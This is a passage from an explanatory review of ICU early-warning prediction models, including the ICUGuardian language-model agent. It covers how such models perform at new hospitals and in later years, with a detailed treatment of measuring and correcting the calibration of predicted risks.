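The team trained a random forest and broke it into 3,198 if-then rules, such as "blood pressure is falling and heart rate is rising", with a threshold for each. A statistical filter cut these to 389. Doctors then removed implausible rules and revised the rest, leaving 180. When the alarm sounds, staff can see which rule set it off, and a single rule is much easier to check than the output of hundreds of trees.

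In MIMIC-III, the system caught 1,045 of 2,529 events (41%), with a median warning of 20 minutes. The original random forest, with its threshold set to balance precision and recall, caught 1,109 events with a median warning of 40 minutes. The rules were more precise and clearer but gave half as much warning. Twenty minutes is enough to reach the bedside and start a drug, but often not enough to find out why the patient is getting worse.

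Wang and colleagues report a precision above 70% and 0.049 alerts per patient-hour, which is again about 23 a day for 20 beds. Over 386,282 monitored hours, that rate gives about 18,900 alerts. If 70% were correct, each of the 1,045 detected events had almost 13 correct alerts on average. This is possible because the scoring rule counts a new alert after a gap of only one minute. A nurse who hears 13 alerts about the same fall in blood pressure learns of only one problem, so the precision is much less impressive than it looks.

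Recording speed also mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Going from one reading a minute to one a second raised the random forest's AUROC in MIMIC-III from 0.82 to 0.83, while adding laboratory results and patient details raised it to 0.86. The team tuned the random forest on its own hospital's test patients, so the MIMIC-III results are a fairer measure of its performance. Some of the authors work at Mindray, which made the hospital's monitors.

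### A language model that watches the record

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a quite different system, ICUGuardian, in which a large language model, Qwen3.5, reviews the patient's record every hour. One part of the system writes a monitoring plan from clinical guidelines, another keeps a running account of the patient's condition, and a third proposes alerts. Fixed rules then block an alert if the treatment has already begun, or if staff have already been warned about the same problem and nothing has got worse.

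Researchers tested ICUGuardian, a language model with long-term memory and alert rules, by replaying 100 past ICU stays hour by hour, using records from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Northwestern database. One task was to warn that a patient would soon need a vasopressor, a ventilator, kidney support or a blood product. ICUGuardian caught 48 of 61 such events (78.7%) with 271 alerts. The same language model without the memory and alert rules caught 41.0% with 876 alerts, so much of the improvement came from keeping track of the patient and suppressing repeated alerts.

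Of the 271 alerts, 195 had no matching event, though some of these may still have been reasonable. For 128 alerts, the patient never received the treatment in question during the stay, but 83 of these alerts coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure. Three ICU doctors also reviewed 46 alerts, which came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, and judged the timing appropriate in 82.6% of their ratings.

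ICUGuardian outperformed conventional machine-learning models, which each caught fewer than half of the events. The comparison was not quite even, because the team trained those models to predict treatment within six hours but scored them on the period from the first sign of need to the start of treatment. LightGBM, one of the two conventional models that caught the most events, raised 72 alerts for every event it caught. The team describes a 12-hour silent period after alerts from its simple threshold rules but none for these models. A silent period like the one in circEWS would probably have removed many of the repeat alerts.

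The 271 alerts amount to about 17 a day for 20 beds, but ICUGuardian also gives alerts for abnormal readings and failing organs, which bring the total to at least 52 a day. The team deliberately favoured stays that contained events, so the alert rate could differ in an ordinary unit, and precision would be lower among typical patients.

Leakage may also have improved the system's performance, because laboratory results in the MIMIC-IV and Northwestern records became visible to it when staff took the sample, before the bedside team could have seen them. The evidence on circulatory failure in particular is limited, since the comparison of blood pressures included only 19 vasopressor starts.

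## Testing in other hospitals and in later years

Most of the results so far come from the hospital that supplied the training data. External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, and temporal validation means testing it on patients from later years. Clinicians always use a model on patients admitted after its training data were collected, often in a hospital with different staff, equipment and software. Both tests are therefore closer to real use than a random split.

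### What changes between hospitals

The patients may differ from those the model was trained on. Londschien and colleagues' nine databases include one from a Chinese children's hospital. A heart rate of 140 is alarming in a resting adult but normal in a baby, so a model trained on adults would rate many stable babies as critically ill. Most differences are less extreme, such as older patients or more heart surgery, and mainly change how common each combination of measurements is.

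Treatment policy can change what a measurement indicates about a patient's risk. Vasopressors raise blood pressure in every hospital, and patients on them die more often because doctors give these drugs to very ill patients. But how ill a patient has to be to receive them varies between hospitals. A model trained in a unit that starts norepinephrine late will associate the drug with a high risk of death, so it will overestimate the risk for many patients in a unit that starts the drug early.

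The measuring device affects the recorded values. A catheter in an artery measures blood pressure continuously, whereas an arm cuff takes readings at intervals and can miss a brief drop. An input such as "lowest MAP in the last four hours" will therefore tend to be higher in a unit that relies on cuffs, even if the patients are identical.

Charting habits determine which values a model receives and when. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) measured how well a model's use of these habits carries over to other hospitals. Pike trained models on 7,762 Boston patients from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals. The table gives the AUROC for three versions of the inputs.

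| Inputs | Later Boston patients | eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| The same, plus trends, severity and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| The same, plus when and how often staff measured | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved the predictions in both Boston and eICU. Measurement times helped only in Boston, and they slightly worsened the predicted probabilities in eICU when Pike gave every hospital equal weight. A falling blood pressure probably means much the same in Boston and Texas, but testing habits differ.

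Pike also deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, to imitate a broken data link, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of measurements at random. Losing the last 12 hours worsened predictions more than random deletion did, and the difference was more than four times as large for the version with measurement times as for the version with trends alone.

### How much accuracy models lose

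Only 84 (14.7%) of the 572 studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed tested a model at a new hospital, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital, and in about half of cases it fell by more than 0.05. The drop was about the same for models that predicted death as for other models.

The results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The average comes from a statistical method that gives extreme results little weight, so the plain average may be worse. Teams that test their models elsewhere may also have designed them to work in new settings, in which case models never tested elsewhere would lose more performance.

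The reviewed tests also cover few hospitals. MIMIC or eICU supplied data for 83.3% of the validated studies, and 36 of the 84 used no other data. A good result in these tests often shows only that a model developed at one Boston hospital works in a group of other US hospitals from 2014 and 2015, or the reverse. Rockenschaub and colleagues advise choosing test hospitals that resemble those where the model will be used, so a team that wants to sell a model in Germany would test it in several German hospitals.

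A model's AUROC may drop at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to rank by risk, even if the model itself is sound. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest training a second model on the new hospital's own data for comparison. Suppose an imported model scores 0.80. If the local model reaches only 0.81, the patients are hard to rank and the imported model is nearly as good as any available. A local score of 0.88 would show that these patients can be ranked much better than the imported model ranks them.

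*TWICE* (2026) describes a model that generates possible continuations of a patient's record, trained at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Its average AUROC over 17 tasks was 0.830 there, 0.763 in eICU and 0.737 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from another hospital in the same city. A conventional model trained on the same patients scored 0.829 at Mass General Brigham, 0.734 in eICU and 0.741 in MIMIC-IV. The team concludes that most of the loss comes from differences between the databases. That seems right, but neither model had trained on the new data, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of harder-to-predict patients from that of badly matched variables.

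Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients*, used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a heart patient's circulation would deteriorate later in the stay. They trained models on each of two databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and tested them on both. A random forest trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.870 on MIMIC-IV and 0.841 on eICU. One trained on eICU scored 0.883 on eICU and 0.852 on MIMIC-IV. These losses of about 0.03 are close to the average in the review, though the team calls the result exceptional.

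Testing both ways is a good design, since it can show whether models trained on one database perform worse than those trained on the other. But the paper has problems that make its figures hard to trust. It gives the random forest an AUROC of 0.914 in one place and 0.949 in another, without reconciling them with the lower figures. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, isn't in the list of inputs, yet it ranks as the third most important predictor, and raised creatinine is part of the outcome. The average blood pH in eICU is 7.0, a life-threatening level, so many of those values are probably wrong. The listed exclusions don't cover patients who had already deteriorated on the first day, so the model may partly be detecting problems that staff could already see.

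### What a stable AUROC can hide

In the study by Gao and colleagues, 44.0% of MIMIC-IV patients deteriorated, compared with 15.5% of eICU patients. An alarm with 80% recall and 75% specificity in both databases would therefore have a precision of 72% in MIMIC-IV and 37% in eICU, even with the same AUROC.

A separate problem is that an alarm threshold chosen at one hospital can produce many more alarms at another. Suppose the threshold is a risk of 30%, and a difference in the data doubles every score at the new hospital. The patients keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but everyone who would have scored above 15% now sets off the alarm. The Seoul mortality model's alarm rate more than quadrupled in eICU, although its AUROC there was still 0.886.

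Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the models' AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on a score for timely warnings, the models did worse there than if they had made no predictions.

A model's ranking of patients can worsen from one dataset to another while its calibration improves. Pike's model with trends ranked patients better in later Boston years than in eICU, but its predicted probabilities matched the observed death rates more closely in eICU. Pooled results can also hide poor results at single hospitals. Adding trends improved Pike's predictions across eICU as a whole, but not in about a quarter of its hospitals.

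The first test of an alarm at a new hospital should use the threshold set at the original hospital and report recall, precision and alarms per bed per day. Choosing a new threshold on the test patients hides the missed events and false alarms that staff would have faced in the first week of use.

### Later years in the same hospital

When the Boston hospital changed its charting software in 2008, the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Nestor and colleagues measured the effect on predictions by training models on all earlier years of MIMIC-III and testing them on the following year. When each code was a separate input, the columns a model had learned to use were empty for new patients, and the AUROC of a random forest for predicting death in the ICU fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year.

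The team then grouped 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The table shows the largest drop in AUROC for each model. GRU-D is a recurrent network that explicitly accounts for missing values.

| Model | Separate codes | Grouped by concept |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
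| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the drop in performance therefore came from the way the data were stored. Automatic methods worked less well than the manual grouping. Matching codes by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. Compressing the inputs statistically gave worse results than leaving them unchanged.

The models in the test were retrained every year, but this didn't solve the problem caused by the software change. When the old and new codes were treated as separate inputs, most models recovered slowly because nearly all of their training data still used the old codes. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records. A hospital that changes its software should map the new codes to the old inputs before turning the model back on.

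Testing on a random split of patients from all years would have hidden much of the drop in performance. With separate codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 when it predicted future years. With grouped codes, it scored 0.86 on a random split and averaged 0.85 on future years.

Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, found a similar failure in MIMIC-IV. They built sepsis models with inputs like those of two commercial products, from Epic and Dascena, because the products are not public. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. In October 2015 the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. The table gives the AUROC of a simple recurrent network in each period. The sepsis rows use the Epic-like inputs.

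| Task | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Sepsis, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Death in the ICU | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |

By 2017–2019, the network with diagnosis codes performed barely better than chance. The codes had added little on a random split, where the network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them. They were probably also a form of leakage.

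The collapse may be partly due to how the team set up the inputs. For five of the nine chronic conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure, the published list contains only new-style codes, so those inputs would have been "no" for every patient during training. The network also rescaled each input by how much it had varied in training, so the first "yes" after 2015 could have produced an extreme value. The team warns that its results don't measure the performance of the commercial products.

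The diagnosis codes don't explain the whole drop, because logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without them. Staff were also taking fewer samples for infection early in the stay, and the definition of sepsis depends partly on when they take those samples. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, so the outcome being predicted had changed. The recorded onset of circulatory failure has the same weakness, because it depends on when staff test lactate.

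Identifying a death requires no such test, which may be one reason the mortality model held up. Similarly, in Pike's results, models trained on the years up to 2012 still had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 in Boston patients from about 2013 onwards. A model's age seems to matter less than changes to the codes, tests or treatments it depends on.

There is less evidence on how well models predict circulatory failure in later years. Hyland and colleagues trained circEWS on earlier patients and tested it on patients from 2016. The Bern data end in June of that year, so the test covers at most six months of one department's practice. It can't show how well the alarm would work after a change in the charting system or the blood pressure target.

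### Training on local patients

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on patients from the hospital that will use it. Hyland and colleagues tried this with circEWS-lite, the compact version of their alarm. Its AUPRC was about 0.60 in Bern and 0.45 on MIMIC-III without retraining. Fine-tuning it (continuing the training on some of the new hospital's patients) raised the MIMIC-III figure to about 0.55. They advise each hospital to train the system on its own data.

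Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the loss. The true gap may be larger than measured, because circulatory failure is probably more common in the Boston data, and a higher event rate raises the AUPRC baseline. Under the stricter labels of Londschien and colleagues, circulatory failure follows 5.2% of time points in Bern and 13.4% in the older part of MIMIC-III.

Londschien and colleagues worked out how many local patients a hospital needs before outside data stop being useful. They compared a boosted-tree model trained only on other hospitals, the same model refitted to local patients, and a new model trained only on local patients. Refitting keeps the rules that each tree uses to group patients, such as whether lactate is above 4 mmol/l, but adjusts the amount added to the prediction for each group. This takes fewer patients than learning the rules from scratch.

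With very few local patients, the outside model did best when used unchanged. With more, it was better to refit that model to local data, and with many, a model trained only on local data did best. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the task. The outside data added nothing once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

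A unit with 500 admissions a year would need at least three years to collect 1,500 patients and 20 years to collect 10,000. Refitting is therefore the realistic choice for most single units, while a large hospital group could train its own model. Hospitals unlike those in the training data are exceptions. At the children's hospital, outside data were only about as useful as data from 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

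A model trained on a hospital's own data learns local habits of care, including bad ones, and has to be retrained when those habits change. The hospital also has to keep its most recent patients out of the training data so that it can test the model fairly. If an existing model ranks patients well by risk and only its probabilities are wrong, recalibrating it takes much less work than retraining it locally.

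### Training on many hospitals

A model trained on many ways of charting and treating patients should depend less on any one of them, and Pike found some evidence for this. Measurement times had given no clear benefit when a model trained in Boston was tested in eICU. When Pike trained on eICU's many hospitals instead, measurement times improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of the training and in Boston. The variety of hospitals seems to have mattered more than the number of patients. The improvement remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original Boston set. Measurement times still gave no clear benefit in eICU when Pike added the later Boston patients to the original Boston set, nearly quadrupling it.

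Federated training lets hospitals train a model together without sharing records. Each hospital updates the model on its own computers and sends out only the updates. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a study with 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations from three US health systems. The approach kept most of the performance of training on pooled data. It avoids the privacy problem, but hospitals still have to convert their records to a common format, as these three systems did before training.

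Anchor regression uses the differences between hospitals during training. The method looks for a model whose average error is similar in every hospital, on the assumption that such a model will also cope better with a new one. Training minimises:

loss = sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over hospitals of [patients × (average error)²]

Suppose a model predicts lactate for two hospitals with 100 patients each, and its predictions are on average 0.2 mmol/l too high in one and 0.2 mmol/l too low in the other. The second sum is then 100 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.04 = 8. If γ is 1, the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary regression. If γ is 5, the penalty is (5 − 1) × 8 = 32, and the model can reduce it by relying less on inputs whose meaning differs between the two hospitals.

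Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees and tested it on about 400,000 patients. It reduced the error in predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead by around 1% for four of the databases and around 3% for the children's hospital. For lactate and circulatory failure, it tended to help only in some hospitals, often the most unusual ones.

The team argues that even small percentage gains matter, because in some databases a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the improved result. But these gains depend on a good choice of γ, which a developer has to make without data from the new hospital. The usual procedure, which leaves out one training database at a time, typically picked values between 1 and 4. The team considers these reasonable for ordinary adult units but too low for the unusual hospitals, where the method can help most. In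 any case, a model trained on fewer than 100 patients from the children's hospital could predict creatinine there as well as the model trained elsewhere.

Anchor regression is quick to try because training takes a minute or less on a large server. It seems most useful for a hospital that has no usable records of its own yet. The team calls the predictions for new hospitals "rather poor" and says that data from even a few local patients would be highly beneficial.

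### Pretrained models

A pretrained model, or foundation model, learns general patterns from a very large set of records. Users can then adapt it to a particular task or hospital, or sometimes apply it without further training. ICareFM and PULSE-ICU are foundation models for intensive care.

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called ICareFM. The full preprint appeared in April 2026, after a preview the year before. According to the abstract, the training data cover 650,000 stays and more than a billion measurements from the United States, Europe and China. ICareFM learns to predict how soon events will happen, using the later part of each record as the answer, so nobody has to label outcomes by hand. The abstract reports that it consistently outperformed conventional models and earlier foundation models, including in hospitals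 and on tasks that were not part of its training.

The size of the benefit for a new hospital is less clear. Londschien and colleagues, who share several authors with the ICareFM team, report that ICareFM performs about as well at a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to what they found with boosted trees. They also cite a scaling rule from the ICareFM work, in which four times as much outside data gives roughly the same gain as twice as much local data. To match the effect of doubling its own records, a hospital would therefore need a model trained on about 2.6 million stays instead of 650,000, which is several times the number in the main open databases combined.

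Outsiders have had limited ways to check ICareFM. In September 2025, Jagd, DeVries and Winther noted in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* that neither the model nor its code was open. After the April 2026 release, Burger and colleagues' project page still listed a downloadable version of the pooled data as work in progress.

Jagd and colleagues released a smaller open model and adapted it to predict death in a database not used in pretraining. It outperformed models trained from scratch, particularly when local data were scarce. The advantage of such pretrained models often shrinks when data are plentiful. The generative model in *TWICE* did no better than the conventional model in its original setting or in MIMIC-IV, but scored 0.029 higher in eICU.

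Outside intensive care, *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* applied a model pretrained on US records to predict length of stay in an Italian hospital. The model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a method based on simple counts of recorded items. The simple counts did better in some departments, including oncology and rehabilitation.

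In *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, Moffett and Weissman (2026) argue against expecting much from foundation models at the bedside. Researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for intensive care, but hospitals have used only a handful, and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials. Moffett and Weissman accept that a foundation model could improve accuracy and work in more hospitals, but argue that this would not remove the main obstacles to bedside use.

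That objection remains unanswered for ICareFM and the other models here, because their published results measure predictions on stored records, not what happened to patients after staff saw a prediction. Better transfer is still useful, because a hospital that starts with a model that already works fairly well on its patients needs fewer local records and less specialist work before it can run a trial.

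A hospital offered a pretrained model can test it on its own most recent patients against two simpler alternatives: a boosted-tree model from elsewhere refitted to local data, and one trained only on local data. If the pretrained model doesn't clearly beat both, the hospital has little reason to adopt a system that is harder to inspect and maintain.

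## Checking and correcting predicted probabilities

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still give them the wrong probabilities. In this invented example, two models predict the risk of death for five patients, one of whom died. Both models gave that patient the highest risk, so both have an AUROC of 1.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
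| 1 | died | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | survived | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | survived | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | survived | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | survived | 2% | 40% |
| Expected deaths | | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The last row is the sum of the probabilities. A manager who judged the unit by model B would divide the one observed death by the 3.1 predicted, get a ratio of 0.32 and think the care was outstanding. A doctor using model B would tell the family of patient 2 that the risk of death was 70%, while model A gives 10%.

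Underestimating risk can do more harm than overestimating it. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated ICU staffing based on predicted risks. Lowering every risk by 30% increased the average staff shortage by 83%, while raising every risk by 30% increased costs by 24% and slightly reduced the shortage. Random errors had little effect, probably because they cancel out across patients. Even so, the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that calibration is the performance measure researchers most often leave out.

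### Measures of calibration

The simplest check is average calibration, which compares the number of events with the number the model predicted:

observed-to-expected ratio = number of events ÷ sum of predicted probabilities

A ratio of observed to predicted deaths below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that gives every patient the average death rate has a ratio of 1, even though it can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

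The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting the real outcomes to the log odds of the predictions:

log odds of the event = a + log odds of the prediction

log odds of the event = c + b × log odds of the prediction

The intercept, a, should be 0. If a is −0.40, the real odds are about 0.67 times the predicted odds, so when the predicted risk is 20%, the real risk is about 14%. The slope, b, should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.72 and c at 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 17%. Some papers call c the intercept, but c only describes patients with a predicted risk of 50%, so it doesn't show whether the model overestimates risk on average.

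A calibration curve plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk, in about ten groups of patients or as a smooth line. It can show, for example, that a model's predictions are accurate at low risks but too high at high risks, a pattern the intercept and slope can miss. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. A unit with 40 deaths a year would need five years to record 200 deaths, so it may have to rely on the intercept and slope. The curve can also hide errors in subgroups. If a model's risks are 10 percentage points too high for surgical patients and 10 points too low for an equal number of medical patients, the combined curve looks perfect.

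Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the grouped curve to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of [share of patients × |average predicted risk − observed event rate|]

It doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of groups.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise:

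Brier score = average of (p − y)²

In the table, model A has a Brier score of 0.011 and model B has a score of 0.254. Giving every patient a 20% risk would score 0.16, so model B does worse than that constant prediction despite its perfect ranking. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so a poor score doesn't show which of them is the problem. It also depends on the event rate π. Predicting π for every patient scores π × (1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. Brier scores from different groups of patients are therefore not directly comparable.

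Many ICU papers use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. It gives a p-value, which doesn't measure the size or direction of the error and tends to be significant in any large study. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* reports a significant result for SAPS 3 in 5,033 Mexican patients, but its more useful finding is that the score ranked these patients well and overestimated their mortality.

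### Why probabilities go wrong

An overfitted model makes predictions for new patients that are too extreme, so the calibration slope falls below 1. A different event rate or a change in treatment more often makes the predicted risks too high or too low overall.

Developers cause a much larger error when they rebalance the training data. Because deaths are rare, they may discard survivors' records or duplicate those of patients who died until the two groups are equal. The model then learns from data in which half of the patients die. If the real death rate is π, rebalancing multiplies the predicted odds of death by about (1 − π) ÷ π. At a death rate of 8.1%, a patient with an average risk gets a prediction of about 50%.

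van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on ovarian tumours, 19% of which were malignant in the training data. The formula gives odds 4.2 times too high, or an intercept of −1.44. The team measured intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing, and 0.06 without it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 either way. Rebalancing did raise recall at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold of the ordinary model to 19% had a similar effect without distorting the probabilities. According to *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, other researchers have found the same overestimation in machine-learning models.

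The Seoul mortality model may be an example. Lim and colleagues discarded survivors' data during training and report an ECE of 0.146 in Seoul and 0.199 to 0.254 in the foreign databases. Only 1% to 2% of the readings came before a death, so even a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an ECE of no more than about 0.02. If the team calculated the error on the full data in the usual way, nearly all of it must be overestimation, although they conclude that the model underestimates risk. They tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides every log odds by the same number. That changes the spread of the predictions but leaves a predicted 50% at 50%, so it can't undo the shift that rebalancing causes.

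### Correcting for a different event rate

If the event rate at a new hospital is known, a developer can adjust the predictions without any other local data:

new odds = old odds × [new rate ÷ (1 − new rate)] ÷ [old rate ÷ (1 − old rate)]

Suppose a model was developed at a hospital where 3.1% of time points precede circulatory failure, and a second hospital with a rate of 1.8% wants to use it. A predicted probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429. The odds of the outcome are 0.0320 at the first hospital and 0.0183 at the second, a ratio of 0.573. Multiplying the predicted odds by this ratio gives 0.429 × 0.573 = 0.246, a corrected probability of about 20%.

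The formula is exact if the original predictions were right and the hospitals differ only in the proportion of patients who have the event. Patients who go on to have the event must look the same in both hospitals, as must patients who don't. The formula fails if the new hospital has fewer events because it admits milder cases. The model already gives milder cases lower risks, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% still has a 30% risk, and the correction wrongly lowers it to 20%.

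The formula also fails when treatment differs between hospitals. Suppose the new hospital has fewer events because staff give fluid early to patients who are bleeding. The formula lowers a predicted 30% to 20% for every patient, although the actual risk may now be 10% for a patient who is bleeding and still 30% for one with a failing heart.

*Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) shows that correcting a model using average risks leaves an error even if a treatment lowered every patient's odds by the same factor. In its example, a model gives half of the patients a risk of 1/7 and the other half 3/5, when the real risks are 1/10 and 1/2. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.67 would fix both groups. But the average predicted risk is 37.1% and the average real risk is 30%, and a correction based on these averages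 multiplies the odds by only 0.73. The shortfall grows as a model spreads patients' risks more widely, so it is largest for models that rank patients well.

The formula sometimes moves predictions in the wrong direction. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients from centres where 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% had it, so the formula would have raised the predictions, but they were already too high. Before applying the formula, a hospital should therefore average the model's predictions for its own patients. If that average already matches the local event rate, the correction will make the predictions less accurate.

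### Recalibrating with local outcomes

A hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can estimate the correction directly. The event counts in the table are rough guides.

| Method | What it changes | Local events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept updating | Multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor | 50 to 100 |
| Logistic recalibration | Also makes the predictions more or less extreme | 100 to 200 |
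| Isotonic regression | Replaces each prediction using any curve that never falls | At least 200, preferably many more |
| Full retraining | Relearns the whole model | Hundreds to thousands |

Intercept updating estimates the number a from the first calibration equation and adds it to every predicted log odds, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues did this with 195 flare-ups of a lung disease, and again with only 45 severe ones. With so few events the estimate is uncertain, and a unit with 40 deaths can estimate the factor only to within about a third in either direction.

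Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, estimates both c and b. The range in the table is an early rule of thumb for measuring calibration, cited in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Isotonic regression can correct a curve that bends, but in a small sample it can also fit random variation. It needs at least as many events as a calibration curve because it essentially fits one.

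Londschien and colleagues' range of 1,500 to 15,000 local patients is a rough guide to how much data retraining needs. If that range held for predicting death, a hospital with a mortality of 8.1% would need records that included roughly 120 to 1,200 deaths before a model trained on its own patients matched the imported one.

The first three methods can't improve the ranking, because they don't change the order of patients' predicted risks. They can also leave errors within groups of patients. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* analysed 77,490 admissions to French ICUs in 1998 and 1999. The original score had an AUROC of 0.858 but markedly underestimated mortality. Recalibration improved the overall fit, but it remained uneven across groups. Adding six facts about the admission, such as age and where the patient had come from, made the fit more even and improved the ranking.

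Recalibration isn't always worthwhile. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) recommends first testing whether a model needs it, because an unnecessary correction adds random error. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) advises against recalibrating when the pattern of errors differs from one test set to another. Recalibrating a model already in use can also mislead, because when staff act on its warnings and prevent events, correct predictions look too high.

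### How calibration changes over time

In *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift*, Rios and Abu-Hanna (2021) measured the calibration of two models after the Boston hospital changed its software. They trained both models on CareVue records from 2001 to 2008 and predicted hospital death for 7,689 later stays recorded in MetaVision. One model was an LSTM that read the record in both directions. The other added a Gaussian process, which compares each new patient with the training patients and gives a prediction closer to the average when the patient resembles none of them.

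| Test | Model | Intercept | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the software change | LSTM | 1.97 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| After the software change | With Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Random split of all years | LSTM | −0.36 | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Random split of all years | With Gaussian process | −0.07 | 1.18 | 0.082 |

The LSTM's predictions after the change were far too low and too extreme. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.11, only slightly worse than the LSTM's. The Gaussian process removed much, but not all, of the error. The test can't separate the effect of the software from that of changes in care between 2001 and 2012.

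A newer test had better results. Uddin and colleagues balanced deaths and survivors when they trained their neural network on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2016, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 to 0.19 before correction. Logistic recalibration on 3,037 other patients from the same years, 399 of whom died, cut the ECE to between 0.010 and 0.015. After recalibration, the intercept was within 0.05 of zero and the slope was 0.90 to 0.98, even for patients from 2020–2022.

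After recalibration, the Brier score was 0.073 for 2017–2019 and 0.085 for 2020–2022. Mortality also rose, from 12.7% to 15.1%, which makes outcomes harder to predict and can raise the score even if the model has not become worse. In both periods, the score was about a third lower than that of a constant prediction.

The same correction worked less well in eICU. It cut the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.088, but the calibration slope was 0.72, so the predictions were still too extreme. For boosted trees, which the team had trained without rebalancing, the Boston correction made predictions in eICU slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.086 to 0.088.

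Pike trained on patients up to 2012 and did not recalibrate the main results. For the model with trends, the intercept was 0.54 and the slope 1.28 in later Boston patients, compared with 0.07 and 1.15 in eICU. The main text doesn't specify which equation the intercept comes from. If it is a, the real odds in Boston were 1.7 times the predicted odds. If it is c, a predicted risk of 10% was nearly right. Pike also tried recalibration after deleting the last 12 hours of measurements. This reduced the loss of performance, but the version that used measurement times still did worse than the version without them, because recalibration can't restore lost information.

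Calibration remained good in Uddin and colleagues' 2020–2022 group, which overlaps the COVID-19 pandemic, but the team did not record who had COVID-19. *Medium-term impacts of the waves of the COVID-19 epidemic on treatments* covers ICU patients in Japan without COVID-19. The ratio of observed to expected deaths stayed between 0.979 and 0.996 in all four waves from April 2020 to July 2021. This shows good calibration on average, but not whether the high or low predicted risks were wrong.

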